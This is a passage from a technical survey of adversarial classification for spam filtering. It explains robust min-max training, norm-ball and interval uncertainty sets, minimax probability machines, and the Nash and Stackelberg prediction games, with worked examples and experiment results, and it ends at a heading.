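Training stops when a full pass adds nothing to the lists, at which point the average worst-case loss is at most ε above the average loss on the lists. The objective calculated from the lists cannot exceed the true objective, because it takes each maximum over fewer versions. The true objective at the final w is therefore within ε of its minimum, even if most of the allowed changes never appeared on a list. The running time grows at most as 1/ε², and Teo and colleagues state that a closer analysis gives 1/ε.

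This argument holds only if the routine finds the true worst case. If it misses damaging changes, training stops too early and the calculated loss is too low.

For large problems, the same researchers used a solver that handles all the examples together, described in their chapter in the book by Quiñonero Candela and colleagues. In each round, it finds the worst version of every example under the current w and adds up their losses. With those versions fixed, the total gives a linear function of w that never exceeds the true training loss. The next w minimises the regulariser plus the highest of the linear functions collected so far. Each round's time and memory are proportional to the number of examples times the number of features, and a few hundred rounds were enough in practice.

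### Scaling word counts

For spam, Teo and colleagues defined an attacker called FSCALE, who can multiply up to K of a message's word counts by factors between l and u. With l = 0 and u = 1, he can do the same damage as FDROP's attacker, and if u is above 1, he can also repeat words typical of legitimate messages.

The FSCALE attacker finds his best move by sorting the words by their contribution to the margin, qⱼ = y·wⱼ·xⱼ for word j. Multiplying the word's count by α lowers the margin by qⱼ(1 − α). This is linear in α, so the best factor is always an extreme, l for a positive contribution and u for a negative one. The attacker compares the two ends of the sorted list and either scales down the word with the most positive contribution or scales up the word with the most negative one, whichever lowers the margin more. He then removes that word from the list and repeats the comparison until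 he has made K changes. With d features, this takes time proportional to d log d.

Suppose the filter has weights +1.5 for "free", +1 for "winner", −1 for "meeting" and −2 for "agenda", and a spam message contains "free" twice and "winner" and "meeting" once each. The words contribute 3, 1, −1 and 0, so the margin is 3. With l = 0.5, u = 8 and K = 2, the most damaging pair of changes is to raise the count of "meeting" from one to eight, which lowers the margin by 7, and to halve the count of "free", which lowers it by 1.5. The margin falls to −5.5 and the hinge loss rises from 0 to 6.5. An attacker who could only delete two words would remove "free" and "winner", leaving a margin of −1 and a loss of 2.

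The word "agenda" has the most negative weight, but the attacker cannot use it because its count is zero, and multiplying by eight leaves it at zero. FSCALE therefore covers a spammer who repeats innocent words already in the message, but not one who adds new ones, as the spammer of Dalvi and colleagues did.

### Tests on digits and spam

Teo and colleagues tested the method on MNIST digits with 20 transformations: 12 shifts of one or two pixels, rotations by 10 degrees in each direction, an enlargement and a reduction by 0.15, and four slanting distortions. They used only 10 to 50 training examples per digit and compared three support vector machines with curved boundaries. The first was trained on the original examples, the second on the originals plus every virtual sample, and the third was the invariant version. With 50 examples per digit, the virtual samples increase the training set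 from 500 images to 10,500.

Both methods that used the transformations were significantly more accurate than the ordinary support vector machine. The invariant version needed about half as many support vectors as the one trained on all the virtual samples. A kernel classifier compares each new input with its support vectors, which are stored training examples, so having fewer of them makes it faster. The test images were the standard ones, with no attack, so the experiment measures how well knowledge about handwriting can make up for a shortage of data, not how well the classifier withstands an attack.

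The spam test and the later FDROP test in the book by Quiñonero Candela and colleagues used the same emails from four inboxes. The researchers chose the settings using separate emails. The last column of numbers is the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen spam message gets a higher score than a randomly chosen legitimate one.

| Training loss | Best settings | Accuracy | AUC |
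|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary hinge loss | – | 74.75% | 83.63% |
| Deletion (FDROP) | K = 14 | 81.73% | 87.79% |
| Scaling (FSCALE) | K = 10, l = 0.5, u = 8 | 83.71% | 89.14% |

Both worst-case losses beat the hinge loss by far more than chance would explain (p < 10⁻³²). Scaling and deletion differed by 2 points, and FSCALE had two more settings to tune. Changing the features made a larger difference. FDROP's accuracy rose to 86.63% in the later test, where the features recorded only whether a word was present and each email's feature vector had length 1. Like the digit test, these tests included no attacks on the classifiers.

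### Intervals and balls

The set of changes FSCALE considers is based on an idea of what spammers do. Other methods define the set as a geometric region around each input, and a formula then often replaces the search for the worst change.

The region can be a box. El Ghaoui, Lanckriet and Natsoulis studied this case in a 2003 technical report, *Robust Classification with Interval Data*, in which each feature value is known only to lie in some interval. Suppose the true value of feature j can be up to rⱼ above or below the recorded one. The worst case moves every feature to whichever end of its interval lowers the margin, so the worst-case hinge loss is

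max(0, 1 − margin + Σⱼ rⱼ|wⱼ|).

The learner can set rⱼ to zero for a feature that senders cannot alter and make it large for one that they can alter freely. This loss is pessimistic for measurement errors because it assumes that they all point in the harmful direction at once. *Interval Data Classification under Partial Information* relaxes this assumption by requiring only that the classifier get each uncertain example right with high probability, given the intervals and the average values. The resulting classifiers are less conservative and have larger margins.

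A norm ball limits the overall size of the change. The attacker replaces x with x + δ, where the norm ‖δ‖, some measure of size, is at most e. The margin changes by y(w·δ). By definition, the dual norm ‖w‖\* is the largest value of w·δ over all δ of size at most 1. The ball is symmetric, so the sign of y makes no difference, and the attacker can lower the margin by exactly e‖w‖\*. The worst-case hinge loss is therefore

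max(0, 1 − margin + e‖w‖\*).

The dual norm depends on the norm used to measure the change. For w = (3, 4), e = 0.1 and an input with label +1, three common norms give the following results.

| Limit on the change | Worst change | Dual norm of w | Fall in the margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean length at most 0.1 | (−0.06, −0.08) | √(3² + 4²) = 5 | 0.5 |
| Each feature at most 0.1 | (−0.1, −0.1) | 3 + 4 = 7 | 0.7 |
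| Sum over features at most 0.1 | (0, −0.1) | max(3, 4) = 4 | 0.4 |

The per-feature bound allows the most damage because the attacker can use the full 0.1 on every feature. The difference grows with the number of features. In an image with 784 pixels, changing each pixel by 0.1 produces a total change with a Euclidean length of 2.8.

The formula also gives a guarantee for any linear classifier, however it was trained. An input with margin m is still classified correctly after any change smaller than m/‖w‖\*. With w = (3, 4) and a margin of 1.2, this limit is a Euclidean length of 0.24, or a change of about 0.17 in each feature. Norm balls are also the usual model of the attacker for neural networks, but the worst loss there has no such simple formula.

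### Known means and covariances

In the minimax probability machine, the opponent chooses a probability distribution instead of changing individual inputs. Lanckriet, El Ghaoui and colleagues (2002), in *A Robust Minimax Approach to Classification*, assume that the learner knows only the mean and covariance matrix of each class. The covariance matrix describes how much each feature varies and how the features vary together. The learner chooses the linear boundary that minimizes the worst-case probability of error over all distributions with these means and covariances.

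For a boundary w·x = b and a class with mean μ and covariance matrix Σ on the correct side, the worst-case probability of an error is

1/(1 + d²), where d = |w·μ − b| / √(wᵀΣw).

The denominator of d is the standard deviation of the score w·x, so d is the number of standard deviations between the class's average score and the boundary. The learner wants the smaller of the two classes' d values to be as large as possible. At the best boundary the two are equal, and the problem becomes

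minimise over w: √(wᵀΣ₊w) + √(wᵀΣ₋w), subject to w·(μ₊ − μ₋) = 1.

The best d is 1 divided by this minimum. The problem is a second-order cone program, a type of convex problem that standard software can solve in about the time it takes to train a support vector machine.

Suppose legitimate mail has an average score of 0 with standard deviation 1, and spam has an average of 6 with standard deviation 2. The best threshold is 2, which is two standard deviations from each average and misclassifies at most 1/(1 + 4) = 20% of each class. Legitimate mail reaches this limit if 80% of it scores −0.5 and the other 20% scores exactly 2. If the scores were normally distributed, the best threshold would still be 2, but the error would be about 2.3%.

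The guaranteed accuracy is often far below the actual accuracy. *Minimax Probability Machine*, an earlier version of the work by Lanckriet, Bhattacharyya and colleagues, compared the two over 50 random splits of several datasets. With a linear boundary, the method guaranteed 84.4% accuracy on breast-cancer data and achieved 97.2%. On diabetes data it guaranteed 31.2%, less than the 50% expected from random guessing, and achieved 73.8%. Its accuracy was comparable to that of support vector machines. The guarantee requires the true means and covariances, but the learner has only estimates from the training data. The 2002 paper allows for errors in these estimates by modifying the data used in the calculation. According to the survey *Theory and Applications of Robust Optimization* (2010), the problem keeps the same form if the true values lie within a bounded region around the estimates.

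The guarantee doesn't cover evasion, because a spammer who pastes "agenda" into every message changes the mean, which the method treats as fixed. If this lowers the average spam score from 6 to 4 in the example, the average is one standard deviation from the threshold, and the worst-case error rises from 20% to 50%.

Takeda, Mitsugi and Kanamori (2012), in *A Unified Robust Classification Model*, derive support vector machines and minimax probability machines from one problem. The learner draws a set around each class and looks for the direction that best separates the two sets in the worst case. If each set is the smallest convex region containing that class's training examples, and the regions do not overlap, the answer is a support vector machine that allows no training errors. The minimax probability machine uses ellipsoids around the two class means and enlarges them at the same rate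 until they touch.

### When worst-case training is ordinary training

Demontis and colleagues relied on a general result linking norm balls to regularisers. It comes from Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*. They considered an attacker with a single budget c for the whole training set. He moves example i by δᵢ, and the sizes ‖δᵢ‖ can add up to at most c. Their theorem is that the two problems

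minimise over w and b: the maximum over all allowed δ of Σᵢ max(0, 1 − yᵢ(w·(xᵢ − δᵢ) + b))

minimise over w and b: c‖w‖\* + Σᵢ max(0, 1 − yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b))

are equivalent if no linear classifier separates the training data perfectly. The first is min-max training without a regulariser, and the second is a regularised support vector machine without an attacker.

The proof compares the two objectives for a fixed w and b. Moving example i raises its hinge loss by at most ‖δᵢ‖·‖w‖\*, so the total loss rises by at most c‖w‖\*. To reach this limit, the attacker needs an example whose loss rises with every further step. Since the data are not separable, the classifier gets at least one example wrong, and the attacker can use the whole budget to move that example.

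The theorem has three conditions:

- The data are not separable. If they are, the regularised objective is only an upper limit on the worst-case loss. A classifier with very large margins on all the examples would have no worst-case loss at all but would still incur the penalty. With the widely used Gaussian kernel the data are always separable, so only the upper limit holds.
- The set of changes for a single example is bounded, contains the option of no change, and allows the attacker to do as much damage in one direction as in the opposite one. Balls and ellipsoids centred on the example satisfy this.
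- The examples share the budget. The attacker must be able to spend all of it on any one example, and he cannot do more in total by spreading it out.

The penalty is the norm of w, whereas the usual regulariser adds (λ/2)‖w‖² to the average loss. Xu and colleagues note that both give the same classifiers once the coefficient is adjusted. For the Euclidean norm, equating the slopes of the two penalties at the solution gives a total budget of c = nλ‖w‖. If a filter trained on 4,000 emails with λ = 0.01 has a weight vector of length 5, it is the min-max solution for a total budget of 200, or an average of 0.05 per email.

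A shared budget and a separate limit on each message lead to different attacks. Suppose w has length 5 and four spam messages have margins of 3, 2, 1.2 and −0.5. Their total hinge loss is 1.5. If the attacker can move each message by 0.1, every margin falls by 0.5 and the total loss becomes 2.3. If he can instead divide a budget of 0.4 among the messages, he raises the loss most by using it all on the last one. Its margin falls to −2.5 and the total loss becomes 3.5, which matches the theorem's value of 1.5 + 0.4 × 5. But the filter was already letting that message through, so a real spammer would gain nothing. With separate limits, he at least brings the third message closer to the boundary.

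Xu and colleagues consider a separate limit on each example overly conservative, because it assumes that the worst case happens to all the examples at once. If n examples share a total budget of c, separate limits that cover every change the budget allows must let each example change by up to c. The total change can then reach nc, and the coefficient of the penalty can be up to n times as large. Their objection is convincing for random noise, and they cite a finding that an ordinary regularised classifier often does better than one with separate limits when the disturbance is neutral. It is less convincing for spam, because the sender can alter every message.

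The theorem also helps explain why regularisation works when there is no attacker. With enough examples, nearly every test input can be paired with a nearby training input of the same class. The test data then resemble a slightly disturbed copy of the training data, so a classifier that withstands small disturbances also does well on new data. Xu and colleagues used this idea in a new proof that support vector machines approach the best possible error as the sample grows. *Theory and Applications of Robust Optimization* describes similar equivalences for least-squares regression and for the Lasso, a regression method that penalises the sum of the absolute weights.

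### What the min-max model adds

For a linear classifier and a shared budget, a learner can therefore get the same result as min-max training from an ordinary support vector machine with the right norm and coefficient. Even with separate limits, the loss differs from the ordinary one only by the term e‖w‖\* inside the hinge. In the game, the norm describes what the attacker can easily change, and the coefficient describes how much he can change.

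The model adds more when the damage depends on the input, as with K deletions, whose damage differs from message to message and so can't be represented by a fixed norm of w. The gains of 7 and 9 percentage points on spam came from transformation sets of this kind. These gains may overstate the benefit, since Teo and colleagues compared the model with a support vector machine that used the squared Euclidean penalty and did not test the maximum-norm penalty.

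FDROP and the invariant support vector machine also keep an ordinary regulariser. *Gaussian Robust Classification* (2011) observes that most earlier robust classifiers started from a regularised support vector machine and changed its loss. In light of the theorem, such a classifier guards against both the listed changes and small changes in every direction.

### Sets that are too large, too small or of the wrong kind

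If the set is too large, the learner can do no better than ignore all the features. Suppose the two classes are equally common and the attacker can move every message a distance e. If e is at least half the distance between the class means, the attacker can make the means coincide. The average worst-case loss is then at least 1 for every w, and ignoring the features by setting w = 0 gives a loss of exactly 1. In the model of Takeda and colleagues, this corresponds to overlapping sets, for which the worst-case separation is negative and the problem is no longer convex.

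A case in *Robust optimization for adversarial learning with finite sample complexity guarantees* (2024) has a related difficulty. The inputs are scaled so that no feature exceeds 1 in size, the absolute weights add up to at most 1, and the attacker's changes can be as large as the inputs. The training loss is max(0, 2 − y(w·x)). Under these limits y(w·x) never exceeds 1, so the loss is always at least 1, the maximum with zero has no effect, and the objective is linear in w. Unless there is a tie, minimizing it puts all the weight on the single feature with the strongest average association with the label, so an attacker who can delete one feature defeats the classifier.

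If the set of transformations used in training is too small, the classifier fails more gradually. Beyond the training limit, a linear classifier's worst-case margin keeps falling at the same rate, ‖w‖\* per unit of change. With w = (3, 4), a message with margin 1.2 still has a margin of 0.7 after a worst-case Euclidean change of 0.1, but is misclassified after one of 0.3.

Choosing the size from data is difficult because the attack has not happened yet. The *Dataset Shift* chapter says that its attacker may be too strong for some problems and recommends choosing K by cross-validation, with K = 0 as an option. But if the held-out data contain no attacks, cross-validation will tend to favour a small K. Xu and colleagues suggest splitting the training set in half and treating one half as a disturbed copy of the other, to measure the size and direction of the disturbance. This can reveal natural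 variation, but not what a spammer will do once the filter is in use.

If the uncertainty set does not match what the attacker can do, training can protect the wrong weights. Suppose a filter gives "free" a weight of +3 and "meeting" a weight of −1, and the attacker can add one word but cannot remove any. He can lower the score by at most 1, by adding "meeting". The theorem's symmetry condition fails here because he cannot do equal damage in both directions. A learner who uses the maximum-norm penalty anyway will shrink the weight on "free", which the attacker cannot exploit. Until that weight falls to 1, the penalty has no effect on the weight of "meeting", the only word he can use to lower the score.

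## Nash-equilibrium classifiers for spam filtering

Min-max training requires only a description of what the attacker can do. A learner who can also estimate the attacker's aims and costs can prepare for the attack he is likely to choose instead of the worst possible one. Brückner and colleagues trained spam filters this way using a static prediction game, a general-sum game in which both players move at the same time.

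### The costs of the two players

The first version of the game, Nash logistic regression, uses the logistic loss log(1 + e^(−margin)). This is a smooth relative of the hinge loss that falls towards zero as the margin grows. The two costs are

learner: L(w, x′) = Σᵢ cᵢ log(1 + e^(−yᵢ w·x′ᵢ)) + (λ/2)‖w‖²

attacker: A(w, x′) = Σᵢ aᵢ log(1 + e^(w·x′ᵢ)) + (μ/2n) Σᵢ ‖x′ᵢ − xᵢ‖².

The weights cᵢ add up to 1, and so do the weights aᵢ. As before, λ weights the regulariser and μ weights the transformation cost.

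The attacker's loss does not depend on the label yᵢ, because the model treats all senders as one player and every sender loses when the filter blocks a message. For legitimate mail (y = −1), the two losses are identical, since both players want the message to get through. For spam, the attacker's loss exceeds the learner's by the score. A spam message with a score of 2 gives the learner a loss of 0.13 and the attacker a loss of 2.13. If the attacker lowers the score to −1, the losses become 1.31 and 0.31. The attacker gains more than the learner loses, so the game is not zero-sum even for spam.

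Setting the slope of A to zero gives the attacker's best response to a filter w. With equal weights aᵢ = 1/n, it is

x′ᵢ = xᵢ − (pᵢ/μ) w, where pᵢ = 1/(1 + e^(−w·x′ᵢ)).

Here pᵢ is the filter's estimate of the probability that the altered message is spam. The attacker moves each message in the direction that lowers its score fastest, by a distance of at most ‖w‖/μ. He hardly changes a message that already has a very negative score, because its pᵢ is close to zero.

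### When equilibrium play is rational

Brückner and colleagues consider equilibrium play rational only if the game has exactly one equilibrium and the players move at the same time, know both cost functions and each other's possible actions, and minimise their own costs. Whether the players meet the conditions on them depends on the application. For example, a learner who is unsure of the attacker's costs needs a game with a probability distribution over those costs. Whether the equilibrium is unique is a mathematical property of the cost functions.

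A game with a single legitimate message shows why uniqueness matters. Suppose the message has one feature, which can take any value and was 0 in training, and λ = μ = 0.1. In one equilibrium, the learner gives the feature a weight of 1.48 and the sender lowers the feature to −1.48. In another, the weight is −1.48 and the sender raises the feature to 1.48. The score is −2.2 in both cases, so the message gets through, and each player's cost is 0.22. In a third equilibrium, the weight and the feature are both 0 and each player's cost is 0.69. But if the learner uses its weight from the first equilibrium and the sender uses its feature value from the second, the score is +2.2 and the filter blocks the message. Each player's cost is then 2.41, although both wanted the message delivered. As λ and μ shrink together, the cost of such a mismatch grows without limit.

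### A flawed proof and its repair

*Nash Equilibria of Static Prediction Games* (Brückner and Scheffer, 2009) stated conditions under which the equilibrium is unique. Brückner and colleagues report that in 2010 Christian Kanzow, a mathematician at the University of Würzburg, found a flaw in the proof. Kanzow then helped develop a corrected theorem and became a co-author of the 2012 paper.

Both proofs work with the players' gradients. Let u stand for the two players' actions together, and let g(u) list the slope of each player's cost with respect to that player's own action. A 1965 theorem by J. Ben Rosen states that a game of this kind has only one equilibrium if

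(g(u) − g(v))·(u − v) > 0 for any two different u and v.

The reason is easiest to see when the equilibria lie inside the sets of allowed actions. No player can then reduce its cost by a small change, so g is zero at every equilibrium. If there were two equilibria u and v, the left side of the condition would be zero, which contradicts the condition.

The condition holds if J, the matrix of derivatives of g, is positive definite, meaning that zᵀJz is positive for every nonzero vector z. The 2009 proof split J into two matrices, showed that the eigenvalues of each have positive real parts, and concluded that the eigenvalues of their sum do too, which is not true in general. For example, the matrix with rows (1, 4) and (0, 1) has only the eigenvalue 1, and so does the matrix with rows (1, 0) and (4, 1), but their sum has rows (2, 4) and (4, 2) and eigenvalues 6 and −2.

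The proof had a second gap. Positive eigenvalues guarantee that a symmetric matrix is positive definite, but J is generally not symmetric. The first matrix in the example has positive eigenvalues, yet zᵀJz is −2 for z = (1, −1).

The 2012 proof checks zᵀJz directly. It gives each message its own sender, which leaves the equilibria unchanged, and multiplies that sender's gradient by cᵢ/aᵢ, which Rosen's theorem allows. It then splits J into three parts. The first contains the curvature of the losses, and if both players' losses have the same second derivative ℓ″, it contributes

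Σᵢ cᵢ ℓ″ᵢ (z₀·x′ᵢ + zᵢ·w)²,

where z₀ and zᵢ are the parts of z that belong to the learner and to sender i. This is a sum of squares and cannot be negative. The second part weighs the regularisers against the players' effects on each other's gradients, and it is positive definite if the regularisation is strong enough. The third contains any remaining curvature of the regularisers and cannot be negative either.

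At least one equilibrium exists if the losses are smooth and convex, the regularisers are strongly convex, and the sets of actions are convex, closed and bounded. The equilibrium is unique if three further conditions hold:

- The two losses have equal curvature, that is, the same second derivative with respect to the score.
- The regularisation is strong enough. For Nash logistic regression, this means λμ ≥ n Σᵢ cᵢaᵢ.
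- The cost of changing one message does not depend on the changes to the others, or each message matters equally to both players (cᵢ = aᵢ).

If every message has weight 1/n for both players, the second condition becomes λμ ≥ 1. The smaller the attacker's penalty for changing messages, the more strongly the learner must regularise. With μ = 8, λ must be at least 0.125, and with μ = 0.5 it must be at least 2. The bound also depends on how each player weights the messages. If there are four messages and each player gives one of them a weight of 0.7 and the others 0.1, λμ must be at least 2.08 when both players favour the same message, but only 0.64 when they favour different ones.

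The condition is sufficient but not necessary. The example with one legitimate message had extra equilibria at λμ = 0.01, but they disappear once λμ reaches 1/4, which is still below 1.

Equal curvature is the most restrictive condition, since it allows the two losses to differ only by a linear function of the score. The logistic losses satisfy it because they are either identical or differ by the score itself. The loss of an attacker who earns a fixed sum for each delivered message does not satisfy it and is not convex either. Brückner and colleagues call equal curvature crucial, because the equilibrium may not be unique if the cost functions differ arbitrarily. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification* (2016) points out that their results cover only particular forms of classifier. *Randomized Prediction Games for Adversarial Machine Learning* (2016) later extended the uniqueness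 theorem to players who choose at random.

### A support vector machine with a smooth loss

The theorem does not cover the hinge loss, which has a corner at a margin of 1 and so has no second derivative there. For the Nash support vector machine, Brückner and colleagues replaced it with a "trigonometric loss". For a margin m and a smoothness constant s, the loss is

- −m, if m < −s;
- (s − m)/2 − (s/π) cos(πm/2s), if m lies between −s and s;
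- 0, if m > s.

This is max(0, −m) with its corner rounded. The attacker's loss is the same function with m replaced by minus the score, so the curvatures are again equal. The equilibrium is unique under the same condition as before, except that λμ must be strictly greater than n Σᵢ cᵢaᵢ.

This version is designed to be sparse. In Nash logistic regression, every training message affects the weights because the logistic loss always has some slope. The trigonometric loss has zero slope beyond s, so messages that the filter classifies correctly by a wide margin do not affect the weights.

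### Two ways to find the equilibrium

Letting the players take turns with best responses may not lead to an equilibrium, as Dalvi and colleagues found when their spammer kept dropping and readopting the same words. The first solver, an inexact line search, makes smaller moves. For any pair of actions, it adds up what each player could save by switching alone. This total, weighted as in the proof, is zero at an equilibrium and positive everywhere else. The solver repeats three steps:

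1. It finds each player's best response to the other's current action.
2. It moves both players part of the way towards those responses, cutting the step to a fifth of its size until the total possible saving falls by enough.
3. It stops if the actions have almost stopped changing.

Under the conditions of the theorem, a small enough step always lowers the total.

Each round of the line search involves solving several optimisation problems, whereas the second solver, an extragradient method, uses only gradients. Plain gradient steps can move away from an equilibrium because each player's step changes the other's slope. Suppose the learner chooses a number w, the attacker chooses a number x, and their costs are wx and −wx. The equilibrium is at w = x = 0. From w = 1 and x = 0, a gradient step of size 0.5 leads to w = 1 and x = 0.5, which is farther away. The extragradient method calculates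 the slopes at this new point, 0.5 for the learner and −1 for the attacker, and uses them to take a step of the same size from the original point. The result is w = 0.75 and x = 0.5, which is closer to the equilibrium than the original point.

In either case, with 400 training emails and 541,713 word features, the attacker's action would consist of over 200 million numbers. Brückner and colleagues therefore described each email by 400 numbers that preserve the inner products between the training emails, which reduced the attacker's action to 160,000 numbers. This representation assumes that altered emails are combinations of the training emails, and it lets a word be partly present, which is impossible in a real email. The researchers expect such extra freedom for the attacker to make the filter more cautious than is optimal, but less cautious than a min-max filter.

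### Four collections of email

The experiments used four collections of email sorted by date. The features recorded which words and other tokens each email contained, leaving out any that occurred only once in the collection. According to Brückner, between 65% and 77% of the emails in each collection were spam.

| Collection | Emails | Features | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email service provider | 169,612 | 541,713 | June 2007 – April 2010 |
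| Public mailing lists, with spam from a spam trap | 128,117 | 266,378 | April 1999 – May 2006 |
| Private mail of the researchers | 108,178 | 582,100 | August 2005 – March 2010 |
| TREC 2007, a public test collection | 75,496 | 214,839 | April – July 2007 |

In most of the experiments, Brückner and colleagues trained the filters on 200 spam and 200 legitimate messages drawn from the 2,000 oldest emails. They used the next 2,000 emails to choose constants and all later emails for testing. They measured performance by the F-measure, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of blocked messages that are spam) and recall (the share of spam that the filter blocks).

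They gave every message the same weight for both players, because they had no information about individual costs. The F-measure doesn't put extra weight on blocked legitimate mail either.

### Does the uniqueness condition matter in practice?

To test the theorem, Brückner and colleagues ran both solvers from random starting points on random samples of 400 emails, repeating this ten times for each pair of constants. When λμ was at least 1, the two solvers always reached the same equilibrium, up to rounding error. They also did so when λμ was below that threshold by a factor of up to 4, so either the equilibrium was still unique or the solvers were unlikely to find a second one.

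With larger violations, some runs failed to converge or moved toward different equilibria. The paper's text gives the factors as 8 and 16, while the legend of its graph gives 16 and 64. In either case, the condition can be violated somewhat without these problems, but a learner who ignores it can end up with a filter that depends on the solver's starting point.

### The attacker's cost constant

The learner has to choose λ and μ before seeing the attack. Brückner and colleagues tried a grid of values on the held-out emails, hoping that spam had already changed enough between the two periods to show how far senders alter their mail. This worked for λ, because for any fixed μ, the held-out emails gave a value of λ close to the best one for the test data in all four collections.

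Tuning on held-out emails did not work for μ, which had almost no effect on the F-measure there. Both μ and λ mattered much more on the test data. Brückner and colleagues concluded that μ is difficult to estimate without labelled mail from the future or other knowledge of the attacker. For the remaining experiments, they set μ to 8 for Nash logistic regression and 2 for the Nash support vector machine, since these values generally did best on the held-out emails over a wide range of λ.

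This is a serious limitation, because μ is the model's main assumption about the attacker. It determines how far he moves each message and how large λ must be for a unique equilibrium. Equilibrium play requires both players to know μ, but the learner has to guess it. Someone training FDROP also has to guess K, the number of deleted features, so the prediction game replaces a guess about what the attacker can do with one about his penalty for changing messages.

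### Attacks by a player who follows the model

In the next experiment, the learner either ignored the attacker or chose the equilibrium filter, and the attacker either left the emails unchanged or made the equilibrium changes. The players worked from different samples of 400 emails, so the attacker did not know the learner's exact filter. The table shows the average F-measure over 100 repetitions.

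| Collection and method | Ordinary filter, no attack | Nash filter, no attack | Ordinary filter, attack | Nash filter, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider, logistic regression | 0.957 | 0.924 | 0.912 | 0.925 |
| Provider, support vector machine | 0.955 | 0.939 | 0.928 | 0.939 |
| Mailing lists, logistic regression | 0.987 | 0.984 | 0.958 | 0.976 |
| Mailing lists, support vector machine | 0.987 | 0.985 | 0.961 | 0.976 |
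| Private mail, logistic regression | 0.961 | 0.944 | 0.903 | 0.912 |
| Private mail, support vector machine | 0.961 | 0.957 | 0.932 | 0.936 |
| TREC 2007, logistic regression | 0.980 | 0.979 | 0.955 | 0.961 |
| TREC 2007, support vector machine | 0.979 | 0.981 | 0.960 | 0.968 |

The Nash filters did better under attack in every row, and usually slightly worse without one. On the provider's mail, Nash logistic regression did almost equally well in both cases, but it lost 0.033 in F-measure without an attack and gained only 0.013 under one. It therefore gives a higher average F-measure only if the chance of an attack is above about 72%. On the mailing lists, where the loss was 0.003 and the gain 0.018, the chance only has to be above about 14%.

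The attacker in this experiment had the costs and played the equilibrium that the learner expected, so the results show the benefit of the Nash filter when the learner's model of the attacker is right. The ordinary filters may be weaker than these results suggest, because the attacker's changes were the best response to a Nash filter. An attacker who knew that the provider used ordinary logistic regression could have targeted that filter.

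Brückner and colleagues also examined how the attacker changed spam messages. In the Nash logistic regression game on the provider's mail, the attacker added an average of 22.5 words to each spam message and removed 31.2. On the mailing lists, the attacker added 8.6 and removed 10.9. These figures sum partial changes, so adding half of each of two words counts as adding one word. Unlike FDROP, this game lets the attacker add words as well as delete them.

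On average, legitimate messages had at most one word added and one removed, although the model lets senders alter them as freely as spam. This is realistic because few honest senders, except perhaps those of newsletters, write with filters in mind. It also follows from the best-response formula, because the filter already gives most legitimate messages negative scores.

### Filtering later mail

The largest experiment involved no artificial attack. Brückner and colleagues trained 20 versions of every filter on different samples, split the test emails of each collection into 20 consecutive periods, and compared the filters in each period. Besides the ordinary filters, they included Teo and colleagues' support vector machine, set to withstand the deletion of up to 25 words from each spam message, and a support vector machine that used the trigonometric loss without a game.

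The table shows the number of periods, out of 80, in which one filter was significantly better than another, followed by the number in which it was significantly worse.

| Compared with | Nash support vector machine | Nash logistic regression | Deletion-resistant support vector machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary support vector machine | 65–2 | 57–8 | 20–30 |
| Ordinary logistic regression | 71–2 | 59–5 | 29–19 |
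| Trigonometric loss without a game | 74–2 | 70–2 | 47–9 |
| Deletion-resistant support vector machine | 57–3 | 57–5 | – |
| Nash logistic regression | 30–22 | – | 5–57 |

Both Nash filters clearly beat all the others. The same loss without a game never beat the ordinary support vector machine and lost to it in 53 periods, so the new loss does not explain the Nash support vector machine's success. The deletion-resistant filter lost to the ordinary one more often than it won, whereas FDROP had done much better than an ordinary support vector machine when tested on other people's inboxes. Protection against deletions evidently does not help with every kind of change in the mail.

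The comparison does not show that spammers play the equilibrium, or that the Nash filters would withstand spammers who respond to them. The test emails came from existing collections, so their senders could not have been reacting to the filters in the experiment. Some of the changes in the spam may have had nothing to do with filters. Brückner, discussing another method he tested on the same mail, suggests that the older spam might advertise watches and the later spam drugs.

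The experiment measures how well a filter trained on 400 old emails copes with drift over months or years. The TREC results fit this reading, since that collection covers only about three months and the filters performed about equally well on it, with a slight advantage for the Nash support vector machine. The ordinary filters were also at a disadvantage they might not have in practice, where a provider can retrain them on recent mail.

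### Running time and larger training sets

The Nash filters took much longer to train than the ordinary ones. On the provider's mail, with 50 to 3,200 training emails, the line search took up to 150 times as long as the corresponding ordinary method. It usually finished in a few rounds, but each round was slow. The extragradient method had faster rounds but often needed several thousand of them. Neither solver was consistently faster overall.

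The advantage in accuracy was largest for small training sets and shrank as the number of emails grew. Brückner and colleagues conclude that the game is most useful for small to medium samples. Large providers have far more data. Brückner notes that real spam filters train on millions of emails with hundreds of thousands of features, and that the attacker's action requires one number for each feature of each email. For one million emails and 100,000 features, that is 100 billion numbers. *Solving Prediction Games with Parallel Batch Gradient Descent* (Großhans and Scheffer, 2015) addresses this problem by dividing the calculation among processors working in parallel.

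## The Stackelberg prediction game: the classifier moves first

A Nash filter is designed for an attacker who chooses his changes without seeing the filter. But spammers can often probe a filter by sending test messages and checking which ones arrive. Brückner and Scheffer therefore proposed the Stackelberg prediction game, in which the attacker sees the learner's weight vector w before he alters the messages.

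The two cost functions have the same form as in the Nash game. Brückner lists four assumptions behind the Stackelberg solution: the learner moves first, it knows both players' costs and possible actions, the attacker has full access to the filter, and both players minimise their own costs. The attacker no longer has to know the learner's costs or work out an equilibrium. The equilibrium doesn't have to be unique, because all Stackelberg equilibria of a game give the learner the same cost. But the learner still has to know the attacker's costs, including the constant μ that weights the attacker's transformation cost.

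### Why bilevel problems are hard

The learner chooses the parameters w that minimize its largest loss over the attacker's best responses. This is the min-max problem with the attacker limited to the options that are best for him. Those options depend on w, so the learner has to solve the attacker's problem for each w before it can compute the loss.

Such bilevel problems are NP-hard even when all the objectives and constraints are linear, because a linear bilevel problem can contain yes-or-no choices. Suppose the leader picks a number w between 0 and 2, and the follower picks the largest x that satisfies x ≤ w and x ≤ 2 − w. As w increases, the follower's reply rises from 0 to 1 and then falls back to 0, so a leader who wants x to be small has two separate solutions, w = 0 and w = 2. With 20 such pairs of variables, there are over a million combinations, and further constraints can rule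 out most of them without making it clear which remain.

In spam filtering, limits on the features cause another problem. Suppose a feature can't go below 0 and the attacker lowers it by w/μ. As w grows, the altered feature falls steadily until it reaches 0 and then stays there. The attacker's reply has a corner at that point, so the learner's objective may not have the slope an algorithm needs. General methods for bilevel problems replace the follower's minimisation with the equations and inequalities that hold at its solution. According to Brückner and Scheffer, these methods work only for small problems and don't always reach even a local optimum.

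### One number per message

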